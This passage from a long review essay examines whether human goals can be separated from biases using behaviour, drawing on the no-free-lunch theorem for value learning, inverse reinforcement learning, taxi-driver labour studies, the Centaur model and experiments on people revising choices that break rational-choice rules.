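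The size of c matters more. If an explanation's probability halves with each extra bit, as in a common version of Occam's razor, an explanation that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. A sensible decomposition that happened to be the shortest could therefore be far more likely than the one in which the man has no goal, even though their lengths were "comparable". In a published review for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked for an upper limit on c. If c is large, a huge number of explanations count as close to the simplest, so it is less impressive that the degenerate ones are among them.

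Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that a reasonable decomposition is considerably more complex than the simplest one. By "reasonable" they mean that it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They can't define this formally, so they state the claim as a conjecture. The same reviewer complained that an earlier draft assumed the claim without justification, but found their reply convincing. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about people without any experiments on them.

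One reason they give is that human biases are very detailed. If the last digits of a social security number influence what people will pay, a full account must specify by how much, for which goods and for which people. This detail makes the reasonable decomposition long, but it also makes the policy long, because the policy already includes every price that each person would offer. The conjecture requires the decomposition to contain a lot of information that the policy doesn't.

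Their better reason is that someone who knew the whole policy would still have to make many decisions about what to count as a mistake. These decisions are as simple as possible in the degenerate decompositions, where the taxi-lover never makes a mistake and the taxi-hater makes one at every step. A reasonable account has to count paying more because of a social security number as a mistake, but not paying more for better chocolate. People also make these decisions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and work by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox.

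This argument is good but not conclusive, because a description that contains more information can still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Suppose a thermostat's target changes with the month and its sensor's error changes with the humidity. An observer who sees only the room could list the temperature for each combination of 12 months and ten levels of humidity, which takes 120 numbers. But he could work out all 120 from 12 targets and ten errors, which is only 22 numbers. A preference for short descriptions would therefore lead him to separate targets from errors. If a person's goals and biases each affect thousands of different choices, the simplest account of him may separate them too.

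Even then, the observer wouldn't know what the targets were. If he raises all 12 by two degrees and adjusts the ten errors to compensate, he still gets the same 120 temperatures from 22 numbers. He also can't tell that the part that varies with the month is the target and the part that varies with the humidity is the error. Simplicity might therefore show that the passenger's behaviour has two sources without showing which one is his goal.

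Armstrong and Mindermann's last reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and haven't found one. They admit that this is not a proof. A method may exist that is too complicated for anyone to have written down.

### Looking at how the choice is made

The theorem concerns policies only, so it might not apply if we also knew how the passenger arrives at his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix about a poker player called Alice. She has a full house, kings and tens, and can lose only if her opponent Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She could fold, but she calls, so the better hand will win the money.

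If Alice wants money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, she has judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. But the programs behind the call are different. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above half, while the other estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are below half. If we could read Alice's program, we could probably tell what she wants.

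To do so, we would have to know that the part we label "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. We could look for a part that changes with the cards but not with Bob's manner. That would be good evidence about where her estimate comes from, but we would still be assuming that she calls on a high estimate because she wants the money. A woman who wanted to lose, but always confused calling with folding, might run the same program.

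A simpler case shows that the difficulty goes beyond labels. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button until he presses the switch again. We could say that the switch changes which button the machine wants to press, tells it which button is useful at the moment, or makes it press the wrong one. Because the machine's program does nothing else, nothing hidden in it could decide between these descriptions.

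People are much more complicated, which may make the question easier to answer for them. If one process in the passenger's brain stores how much he values San Jose, and we can alter it without affecting how he reads signs or adds up fares, we have a reason to call that process his goal. Experiments would have to show whether human brains contain anything like this, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that they do or don't.

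### Why better predictions are not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we have to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thinks we have made very little progress on this problem, even though it removes every practical obstacle.

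His reason is that we normally judge a model of someone by how accurately it predicts their behaviour. A perfectly accurate model of the passenger would book the same taxis he does, including the one he took because he misread the sign. To do better than he does, a helper needs to know which parts of his behaviour to correct, and it can't learn that just by predicting him more accurately. Christiano concludes that the model of a person's errors is "the main affair".

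Researchers have mostly assumed that people choose the best option with some random noise. Christiano thinks this works in narrow areas such as driving from one place to another, where people know roughly what they are doing, but not for designing a city or running a company. He suspects that a full account of how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be as hard to write as a full account of their behaviour. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants a helper to pursue for them. Omohundro judged his bird by that standard, and it seemed wrong even there.

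The theorem proves that a table of behaviour fits every goal, but a researcher might still hope to find a plausible goal by adding a few obvious assumptions. Christiano argues that this would be hard, though he hasn't proved it impossible. He allows that cognitive science might yield an answer, but he thinks we are more likely to learn from it that the question wasn't well defined.

### What people's agreement about mistakes shows

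People seem to solve this problem every day. If the passenger misreads the sign and boards a taxi to San Rafael, his wife, the driver and a stranger at the rank will all say he made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to these three people as much as to a machine. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasoning fairly well, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

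Some of these assumptions are so ordinary that we hardly notice them. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) show how much we can learn by assuming that a man who bets on tails after a run of heads doesn't care which side wins him the money. We can then conclude from his bet that he thinks tails is due, and use this mistake to find out what he wants. Suppose, after six heads, he arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. We can infer that he prefers blueberries, because he has attached them to the result he thinks more likely. Machine learning researchers have built much more elaborate methods on assumptions like this one.

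The inference to shared assumptions seems sound, but it leaves open where those assumptions come from. Children may learn what to call a mistake by hearing adults use the word. They would be learning from behaviour, but they would also have to assume that adults mostly call the right things mistakes. Alternatively, people may understand others by imagining themselves in the same position. The stranger at the rank wouldn't want to go to San Rafael by accident, so he assumes that the passenger wouldn't either. That is an assumption about how similar people are. It could simply be true or false, so "normative" is an odd word for it.

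If the assumptions are only a shared habit, agreement doesn't make the division between goals and mistakes objective. Nearly everyone sees the Moon as larger near the horizon, but they agree because of how human vision works, not because the Moon is larger there. Creatures who interpreted each other as hating taxis could agree just as firmly, and they would predict the passenger's rides as well as we do.

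People also agree much less about hard cases. Nearly everyone would call the trip to San Rafael a mistake, but they disagree about the Allais paradox and about whether a smoker errs when he resolves to stop or when he lights up. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even one person's account of his own values can change with the order of the questions. If the shared assumptions described something all people have in common, we would need to explain why they don't produce agreement in the cases where we most want an answer.

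Agreement would be better evidence if everyone could turn out to be wrong. Suppose the wife, the driver and the stranger all say the passenger loves taxis. A doctor then finds that he has a memory disorder and forgets, on reaching each city, that he has just been to the other two. They would probably all change their minds for the same reason. Their judgement would then depend on a fact about him, although they would still be assuming that a man who could remember the last two rides wouldn't want another.

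## Estimating goals and biases together from data

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have to assume something about how people's choices depart from their goals, since otherwise every goal fits the behaviour. With such an assumption, they can estimate what a person wants, and sometimes the person's biases too. But if the assumption is wrong, the estimates can be wrong even though the model fits the data just as well.

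### Noisy rationality

The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and that their mistakes are random. Machine learning researchers call this noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality, and *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces it to work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. The probability of choosing an option a rises exponentially with its utility:

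P(a) = exp(β u(a)) / (sum of exp(β u(b)) over all options b).

As in the score for goal-directedness, β measures how reliably the person takes the better option. He chooses at random if β is zero, and almost always chooses the best option if β is very large. With only two options, the formula reduces to

log [P(taxi) / P(train)] = β [u(taxi) − u(train)].

Suppose a traveller takes the taxi to work on 70% of mornings and the train on the rest. The log odds of his taking the taxi are log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so if β is 1, the taxi is worth 0.85 units more to him than the train. A different β would change the size of this gap but not its direction, because the model doesn't allow a negative β, which would describe a traveller who prefers the train but takes the taxi more often.

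It also excludes people with more ordinary failings. Suppose that on half of his mornings the traveller is barely awake and gets into the taxi outside his door. On the other half he thinks about it, and takes the train 60% of the time. He takes the taxi on

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

of mornings, as before. When he thinks about it, though, the log-odds of taking the taxi are log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, which suggests that he prefers the train. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and sees only the totals must conclude that he prefers the taxi. Watching him for longer makes this worse. The standard error of the estimate falls from 0.22 after 100 mornings to 0.02 after 10,000, so the observer becomes more and more certain of the wrong answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when people don't choose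 as the model assumes, it still implies a definite reward function, but not necessarily the person's own.

Noisy rationality is more useful for estimating how a person trades one thing against another. Suppose an extra minute of travel lowers the estimated utility of a trip by 0.05, and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.10. The traveller then values a minute at 50 cents, or an hour at $30. We don't need to know β, because it multiplies both numbers and cancels out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that such estimates can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If a traveller takes a slow train because he hasn't heard about a new, faster one, the model will underestimate how much he values his time.

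### False beliefs and temptation

One remedy is to put particular errors into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, kept the random noise and added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of something d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd),

where k measures how impatient he is. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to a man out walking, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. The doughnut shop is four minutes away and the café is two minutes beyond it. When he sets out, the doughnut counts as 6/5 = 1.2 and the meal as 10/7, or about 1.4, so he heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut counts as 6 and the meal as only 10/3, or about 3.3, so he goes in. Evans and colleagues call a walker naive if he doesn't see this coming. A sophisticated walker foresees it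 and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

For many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, the program calculates how probable the observed walks would be, then weights the result by how plausible that combination was beforehand. In one test, a character ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, but on the way to the café he took a long detour round another doughnut shop. A model without time inconsistency infers that he prefers doughnuts and attributes the detour to noise. The program gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, because avoiding temptation would explain the detour.

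Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54% thought that he preferred the café. They describe this as a majority that agrees with the program, but their margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The two percentages also measure different things, since 59% is the program's confidence and 54% is the share of people who gave that answer, however sure each of them was.

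In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of a single walk. Someone who took the long way to the café might have been avoiding the temptation of doughnuts, or he might have gone to a noodle shop first without knowing that it was closed. People cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the three kinds of explanation that the program rated most likely were also the three that people gave most often. This is better evidence that the program reasons about others roughly as people do. It can't show that either is right about what the walker wanted, because he was fictional. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a standard other than human judgement.

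The program also assumes that impatience is a bias and that the walker's real preferences are the undiscounted ones. As with the smoker, the opposite reading would fit the same walks equally well. If we set the program to treat the walker's feelings at the shop door as authoritative, it would classify the detour as the mistake.

Knowing someone's bias can make their goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards he values more, so his path doesn't show which he prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward he prefers. But an observer who mistook him for rational would conclude that he didn't mind falling into the hole.

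### Learning the bias from examples

People have too many biases for anyone to list them all in advance, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner from data. They used a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and produces a policy. They had to assume that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. They also had to rule out a planner that does the opposite of what its reward function favours, and they tried two ways of doing so. One was to supply some examples in which the person's goals were known. The other was to train the network to plan perfectly before letting it adjust to the person's behaviour.

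Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in small grids, where some squares were good to stand on and others were bad. Some walkers planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, time-inconsistent, overconfident or underconfident, and each kind also had a version with random noise. For each method, they calculated how much reward the walker would get if a perfect planner pursued the inferred goals for it. The average reward was 67% of the maximum when the walkers were assumed to be perfect planners, and 80% when they were assumed to be noisily rational. It was 90% when the network learned the planner from known goals, 86% when it started from a perfect planner, and 3% when it had neither.

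Yet that last network was the best at predicting what the walkers would do. When the walls moved but the goals stayed the same, it predicted 72% of the moves of a walker who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the network that had started from a perfect planner. An exact planning program, which assumed near-perfect choice, predicted only 26% but earned 98% of the maximum reward. The 26% understates the program's accuracy, because several moves were often equally good and it had no way to predict which one the walker would pick. Still, the experiment, in which the true goals were known, bears out Christiano's worry that better predictions needn't mean better estimates of goals.

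Researchers sometimes know a person's goal outside simulations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a player serving in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, so researchers can use his choices to estimate what he believes about his chances. They couldn't do this for the passenger without first knowing his goal. A planner learned from other tasks may not help either. Shah and colleagues note that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so someone who plans well at tennis may plan badly at the taxi rank.

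### When the model of the chooser is wrong

Any model of human error will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much damage a small mistake does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes the standard models tolerate. An observer who assumes noisy rationality is sure to identify the best course of action only if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. The half-asleep traveller breaks this condition because he takes the taxi more often, even though the train is better for him. To also rank all the worse courses of action correctly, the observer needs the person's choices to follow the exponential formula exactly, but may be wrong about β. An observer who assumes that people choose perfectly has no guarantee of a correct answer if that assumption is wrong in any way.

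A wrong β does little harm in general. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the square of the error in β.

Assuming the wrong discount rate is much riskier. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that observers need exactly the right rate to be sure of inferring the right goals, but they presumed that a nearly right rate would give nearly right goals. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that a nearly right rate does not guarantee this.

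Suppose the passenger can travel from San Francisco to San Jose directly or by way of Berkeley, and goes through Berkeley because he likes that route slightly more. He discounts the second ride by 10%, but an observer thinks he discounts it by 9%. The observer could conclude that the direct ride is worth 0 to him, the ride to Berkeley −909 and the ride on to San Jose 1,000. By the observer's reckoning, going through Berkeley is worth

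−909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1,

which explains why he does it. But with the correct discount rate it is worth

−909 + 0.90 × 1,000 = −9,

so a helper who later learned the correct rate and relied on the inferred goals would send him by the direct route. The smaller the mistake about the discount rate, the larger these imaginary pleasures and pains have to be, but no finite number of observations of his route would exclude them.

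Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Two unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred goals about 0.5 from the true ones. So can any error about how the person thinks the world works, such as how often he expects the train to be late.

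These are worst cases. Nobody hates a ride to Berkeley 909 times as much as he likes his favourite route, and an observer who ruled out such extreme tastes in advance would avoid this mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible goals may help, provided the true goals are not excluded. But the observer would then be relying on prior knowledge of what people want, and it is harder to say which tastes are impossible for someone with a habit as unusual as spending his afternoons riding around in taxis.

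### Short foresight, biased users and shared values

Much of the newer work uses data from real people or looks for better ways to separate bias from value. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people who guided a simulated pedestrian across roads and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people consider the whole future, but Kim and colleagues assumed that people look only a short way ahead, by an amount that depends on the situation. In the driving task, their model mixes policies with planning horizons of 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

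They tested both methods on episodes not used for training. The new method predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions, up from 55%, and 72% of the drivers', up from 63%. The depth of planning it inferred also correlated with how anxious or impulsive participants said they were. The questionnaires are useful separate evidence, because a mixture of several policies can fit more kinds of behaviour than a single policy, so higher accuracy alone wouldn't show that people really differ in foresight.

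The goals inferred by the two methods were broadly consistent, so the better account of planning improved the predictions without greatly changing what people seemed to want. This is encouraging, but both tasks gave participants a score to aim for. The model also doesn't show whether looking three seconds ahead is a failure of foresight or a sensible way to save effort.

People often learn more from experiences that confirm their hopes than from those that don't. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a passive observer can't tell a person with this bias from an unbiased one whose environment has different payoffs. For instance, if the passenger gives pleasant rides twice the weight of unpleasant ones, he may choose like an unbiased man whose pleasant rides were twice as good. The paper proposes intervening. If we arranged the rides ourselves, we would know how many went well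 and could see whether he learned too much from the pleasant ones. We would still have to judge how good a pleasant ride is for him.

The problem also affects companies that train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers usually assume noisy rationality with the same β for every judgement. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a second language model to estimate whether a bias probably affected each comparison, and lower β if so, which gives the comparison less influence. If someone seems to have picked an answer only because it came first, for example, that choice counts for little. The method depends on the second model recognising biases. It presumably learned to do so from what people have written about them, so the method still relies on the normative assumption, which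 is now harder to inspect because it is inside a neural network.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a method can separate value from bias under explicit assumptions, including that everyone cares about all the things that really matter and that no bias is shared by everyone. In effect, an influence on people's judgements counts as a value if everyone shares it and as a bias if only some do. This is reasonable for judging whether an answer is accurate. It gives odd results for the passenger, because a love of taxis that others don't share would count as a bias, while an error that everybody made would count as a value.

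### Taxi drivers and their daily targets

Economists have had a similar dispute about taxi drivers. New York drivers could choose when to stop work each day, which made them good subjects for a test. A driver who wants both money and free time should work longer on days when hourly earnings are higher and rest when business is slow. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler (1997) found that inexperienced drivers did the opposite. In all their samples of these drivers, hours fell as hourly earnings rose. The average elasticity was about −1, meaning that a day with 10% higher hourly earnings was about 10% shorter.

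Suppose a driver has a daily income target of $240 and goes home once he reaches it. He works eight hours on a day that pays $30 an hour and six hours on a day that pays $40, so he earns $480 in 14 hours. In the same 14 hours, he could earn $490 by working seven hours each day, or $500 by working six hours on the slow day and eight on the good one.

The measurements were open to dispute because economists calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's takings by the hours worked. If a driver earns $240 in eight hours but mistakenly records ten, his day looks both longer and worse paid. Such errors can make it look as if drivers work longer on days when they earn less per hour. Camerer and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using what other drivers earned on the same day.

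Farber looked for the targets directly in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008). He found that drivers might have them, but that a driver's target varied a lot from day to day and most shifts ended before he reached it, so he concluded that targets couldn't be very important. He had also found that the decision to stop depended on hours worked and not on income, as if drivers went home when they were tired. In 2011 Crawford and Meng re-analysed his data, assuming that drivers have targets for both hours and income, based on what they could reasonably expect that day. They argued that this explains both Farber's result and the earlier one. On a good day, for example, a driver reaches his expected income early but may keep driving until he reaches his target for hours.

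Farber then obtained a far larger body of data, the records of every trip in every New York taxi from 2009 to 2013. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), he reported that drivers tended to work more when earnings were higher, whether or not they could have expected the increase. This is strong evidence against the idea that most drivers simply stop once they have earned a fixed sum. Drivers who stayed in the job also learned to work longer on good days, while those who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to quit.

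Drivers may still have earnings targets, but ones that change during the day. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that recent earnings strongly affected a driver's decision to stop, while the effect of earlier earnings gradually faded. They explain this with a target that adjusts with a delay. Suppose two drivers have each made $290 after eight hours, $50 more than usual, but one had his lucky fare in the second hour and the other in the eighth. If both had a fixed target of $240, they would be equally likely to stop. If their targets adjust with a delay, the first driver has got used to the idea of a $290 day by the eighth hour, while the second still thinks of $240 as normal and feels that he has done enough, so he is more likely to stop.

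This could reconcile the two sides, since a driver's total income for the day may tell us little about when he stops, even though a late windfall sends him home. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* also found behaviour consistent with an income target among drivers in Singapore who lost money because passengers cancelled or failed to appear. Such losses are mostly luck, so they are less likely than a slow evening to reflect a change in demand that would affect the rest of the shift.

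These estimates don't show whether the driver's target reflects a goal or a mistake. If he wants only money and free time, the target is a mistake that cost him up to $20 over the two days. But he may hate to finish a day with less than he expected, and think that avoiding this disappointment on slow days is worth $20. Economists can estimate how strongly falling short of a target affects when he stops, but they can't tell from this whether falling short makes his day worse or only distorts his judgement. To decide, they need the kind of assumption that Köszegi and Rabin made about the man who bet on tails.

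Drivers who gradually stop using a daily earnings target that costs them money may have learned that it was a mistake. But they may instead have become less bothered by a bad day, in which case the target could have served them well while they used it.

Workers might also use an income target as a tool for self-control. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson collected data from 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya and found that many set their target at the cash they needed that day. Dupas and Robinson suggest that drivers make this rule for themselves because such hard physical work tempts them to quit early.

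Suppose that without his target our New York driver would go home after five hours every day. He would earn $350 over the two days instead of $480, but have four more hours to himself. The target is a costly mistake compared with the best possible plan, but it may be an improvement on what he would really do without it. That depends on whether he judges the value of those four hours correctly in the morning, when he sets the target, or in the afternoon, when he is tired. He disagrees with himself, like the smoker who resolves to quit and then lights up, and we can't tell from his working hours which judgement to follow.

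### Predicting choices without dividing them

Some researchers have dropped the division and tried only to predict what people do. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in words. It contains more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people, and the experiments include memory tests, choices between gambles, and games in which people learn which option pays best.

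Centaur has no separate parts for goals and biases. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, it produces a probability for each possible next choice. Binz and colleagues tested it on participants whose data they had held back from training, and it predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also did well when they changed the number of options or the story around a task.

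Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour but dispute that this makes it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper also argues that the same approach could fit data that has nothing to do with thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Binz and colleagues mostly compare Centaur's outputs with people's, when two systems can produce the same outputs by entirely different processes. This objection is right, but it doesn't show that Centaur's processes are unlike ours. Researchers would have to examine how Centaur reaches its predictions to find out.

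Centaur's success shows that much of what people do in experiments is regular enough to predict without first deciding which choices are mistakes. Psychologists can therefore use Centaur to check their own models. If a model that separates goals from biases predicts much worse than Centaur on the same task, it has probably missed a pattern in people's choices. A model that predicts equally well could still have separated goals from biases incorrectly.

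Predicting people's choices accurately also doesn't show that they have no goals apart from their errors. We could predict a room's temperature from past records whether or not its thermostat had a dial for setting a target temperature. A good enough successor to Centaur might predict that the traveller will certainly take the taxi when he is half-asleep and will take it 40% of the time when he is awake. That would be more informative than a single figure of 70%, but someone who wanted to buy him a season ticket would still have to decide whether to go by his half-asleep choices or his awake ones.

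Centaur also had information that an observer of the passenger lacks. The descriptions in Psych-101 include the experimenters' instructions, which often explain what earns points or money. A model given the instruction "win as many points as you can" doesn't have to infer the participant's goal from choices alone.

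## What people do when shown their own inconsistency

Someone who wants to buy the half-asleep traveller a season ticket could show him the record of his morning trips and ask which choices to rely on. He might say that the taxis were a mistake and ask for the train. If people can pick out their own mistakes, nobody else has to decide which of their choices to discount. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested this idea by showing people where their choices break a rule of rational choice, such as transitivity, and letting them choose again.

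### Whether people choose in circles

The best-known evidence that people have circular preferences comes from a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky. He used five gambles in which the prize fell from $5 to $4 as the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Some people ignored the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize, but took the better odds when choosing between the first and last gambles, which made their preferences circular. Tversky offered each of the ten pairs twenty times, with other questions in between, and counted a person as preferring whichever gamble he chose more than half of the time.

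Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued in 2011 that this method can find a circle in someone who never has circular preferences. Their example is an academic adviser who always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest to the room where she is teaching that day. Her choices over a term form a circle, although distances never do. The taxi passenger could be like her. Suppose that his ranking changes with his mood, and that he spends a third of his time in each of three moods:

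San Jose ≻ Berkeley ≻ San Francisco
Berkeley ≻ San Francisco ≻ San Jose
San Francisco ≻ San Jose ≻ Berkeley.

He will choose San Jose over Berkeley, Berkeley over San Francisco, and San Francisco over San Jose, each two thirds of the time. His majority choices go in a circle, but at every moment he ranks the three cities in a consistent order.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore asked whether a person's choices could come from any mixture of transitive rankings. If P(x, y) is how often he chooses x over y, a mixture has to satisfy

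P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

for every three options. Someone who prefers x to y 90% of the time, and y to z 90% of the time, must hold both preferences together at least 80% of the time, so he must choose x over z at least that often. If he does so only 70% of the time, the left-hand side is 1.1 and no mixture fits him, even though his majority choices look transitive. The test isn't lenient. With three options it excludes a third of all possible combinations of frequencies, while Tversky's method excludes a quarter. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered his data and more than twenty other studies of people and animals. In the many sets of choices they analysed, violations were no more common than chance would produce.

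This doesn't clear the passenger of inconsistency, because the left-hand side is 2 if he takes the next taxi every time. But the test assumes that a person's mood doesn't depend on which pair he faces, and the passenger is offered San Jose only when he is in Berkeley. If being in Berkeley puts him in the mood for San Jose, he could have a transitive ranking at every moment and still keep travelling in a circle.

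Varying preferences also make it harder to interpret how people respond when shown their own choices. If a man chose differently on Monday and Thursday because he wanted different things, he will still give an answer when asked which choice was the mistake, even if neither was.

### Savage's correction

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais gave his problem about gambles to the American statistician Leonard Savage. Savage gave the common answer, which his own theory rules out. He had violated what he called the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Under this principle, if two gambles pay the same in certain circumstances, those circumstances shouldn't affect the choice between them.

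Savage later rewrote the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets. In each of Allais's two problems, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, and the other 11 offered him the same choice in both problems. He changed one of his answers and said he had corrected an error. He wrote that in one sense preferences are subjective and can't be wrong, "but in a different, more subtle sense they can be". Nobody had told him what to want, but he was defending his own principle, so he had more reason than most people to side with it.

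In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky tried the same thing on 29 people who had no theory to defend. They wrote one argument for Savage's position and one for Allais's, and gave each subject the argument against their own choices. When the subjects chose again, the most common pattern still violated Savage's principle. The sample was small, though, and the money was hypothetical.

In a study published in 2024, the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. Sixty people broke the principle at first. They then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them changed their choices to fit the principle. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them went on to break the principle, 31 in the way that Allais defended. The total who broke it rose only from 60 to 61 because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

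If changing one's mind after reflection reveals a mistake, then those 33 people were mistaken to obey the principle, which Savage would hardly accept. He could say that they had been talked into an error, but then we need a way to tell good persuasion from bad, and the subjects' second thoughts don't provide one.

The direction of the violations is more informative than their total. Before subjects read the arguments, violations went in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 were the kind that Allais defended, which people can justify by the value of a guarantee. Nobody offers a reason for the opposite kind, and most people who had made those choices abandoned them. Reflection may have removed careless choices and kept those that people had a reason for. However, subjects read only arguments for Savage or for Allais, which would have pushed the results in this direction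 anyway.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

When an experimenter argues for a rule, subjects may be swayed by the experimenter's authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by confronting people with rules they had picked themselves. Their 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State University students, first saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, a subject decided whether to have it determine choices for her. If she picked transitivity, for instance, and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would determine that she got A over C, and she could be paid whatever A paid.

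There were four rules besides transitivity and independence. Dominance requires choosing a gamble that gives at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of prize. Under branch independence, if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it in both with another outcome shouldn't change the choice. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that someone who takes A from A, B and C also take A when only A and B are available. Consistency means choosing the same way whenever the same pair comes up.

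About 85% of subjects picked any given rule, and 60% picked all six. They might have done this to save effort or to please the experimenters, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, is to choose C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Subjects picked these control rules only about 10% of the time, so they weren't accepting whatever they were shown. But the control rules are so unattractive that the comparison doesn't measure how attractive the real ones are.

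The subjects then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations. Wanting to follow a rule evidently didn't help the subjects follow it. Those who had picked a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, and the difference could be chance.

Finally, subjects saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had picked. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. In 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time, and left the conflict in place 37% of the time. When the conflict was with a control rule, they changed their choices only 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time. The 20% is only a rough estimate of how often people will change their choices to fit any rule on the screen, because people who pick an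 absurd rule may not be typical.

The results were much weaker for independence, the rule that the Allais problem tests. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it in a simpler online experiment with 500 people. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts with it, and changed them to fit the opposite rule in 31% of conflicts with that rule.

Among people who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. This is awkward for the idea that people revise because they see an error, since we would then expect careful reasoners to revise at least as readily as others. One possible explanation is that people rely on a rule when they find a choice hard. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troublesome,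 and switched them all to follow it.

### The same data, rule by rule

*When Choices Are Mistakes* mostly pools the six rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) examined whether subjects corrected violations of each rule more often than violations of its opposite. They found a reliable difference only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In the original counts, subjects changed their choices in 66% of conflicts with transitivity and in none of the conflicts with its opposite. For irrelevant alternatives, the figures were 78% and 14%. For independence they were 34% and 24%, and for dominance the order was reversed, at 29% and 44%. Branch independence (55% against 25%) and consistency (79% against 43%) look more promising, but subjects had only eight conflicts with the opposite of branch independence and seven with the opposite of consistency,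 so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

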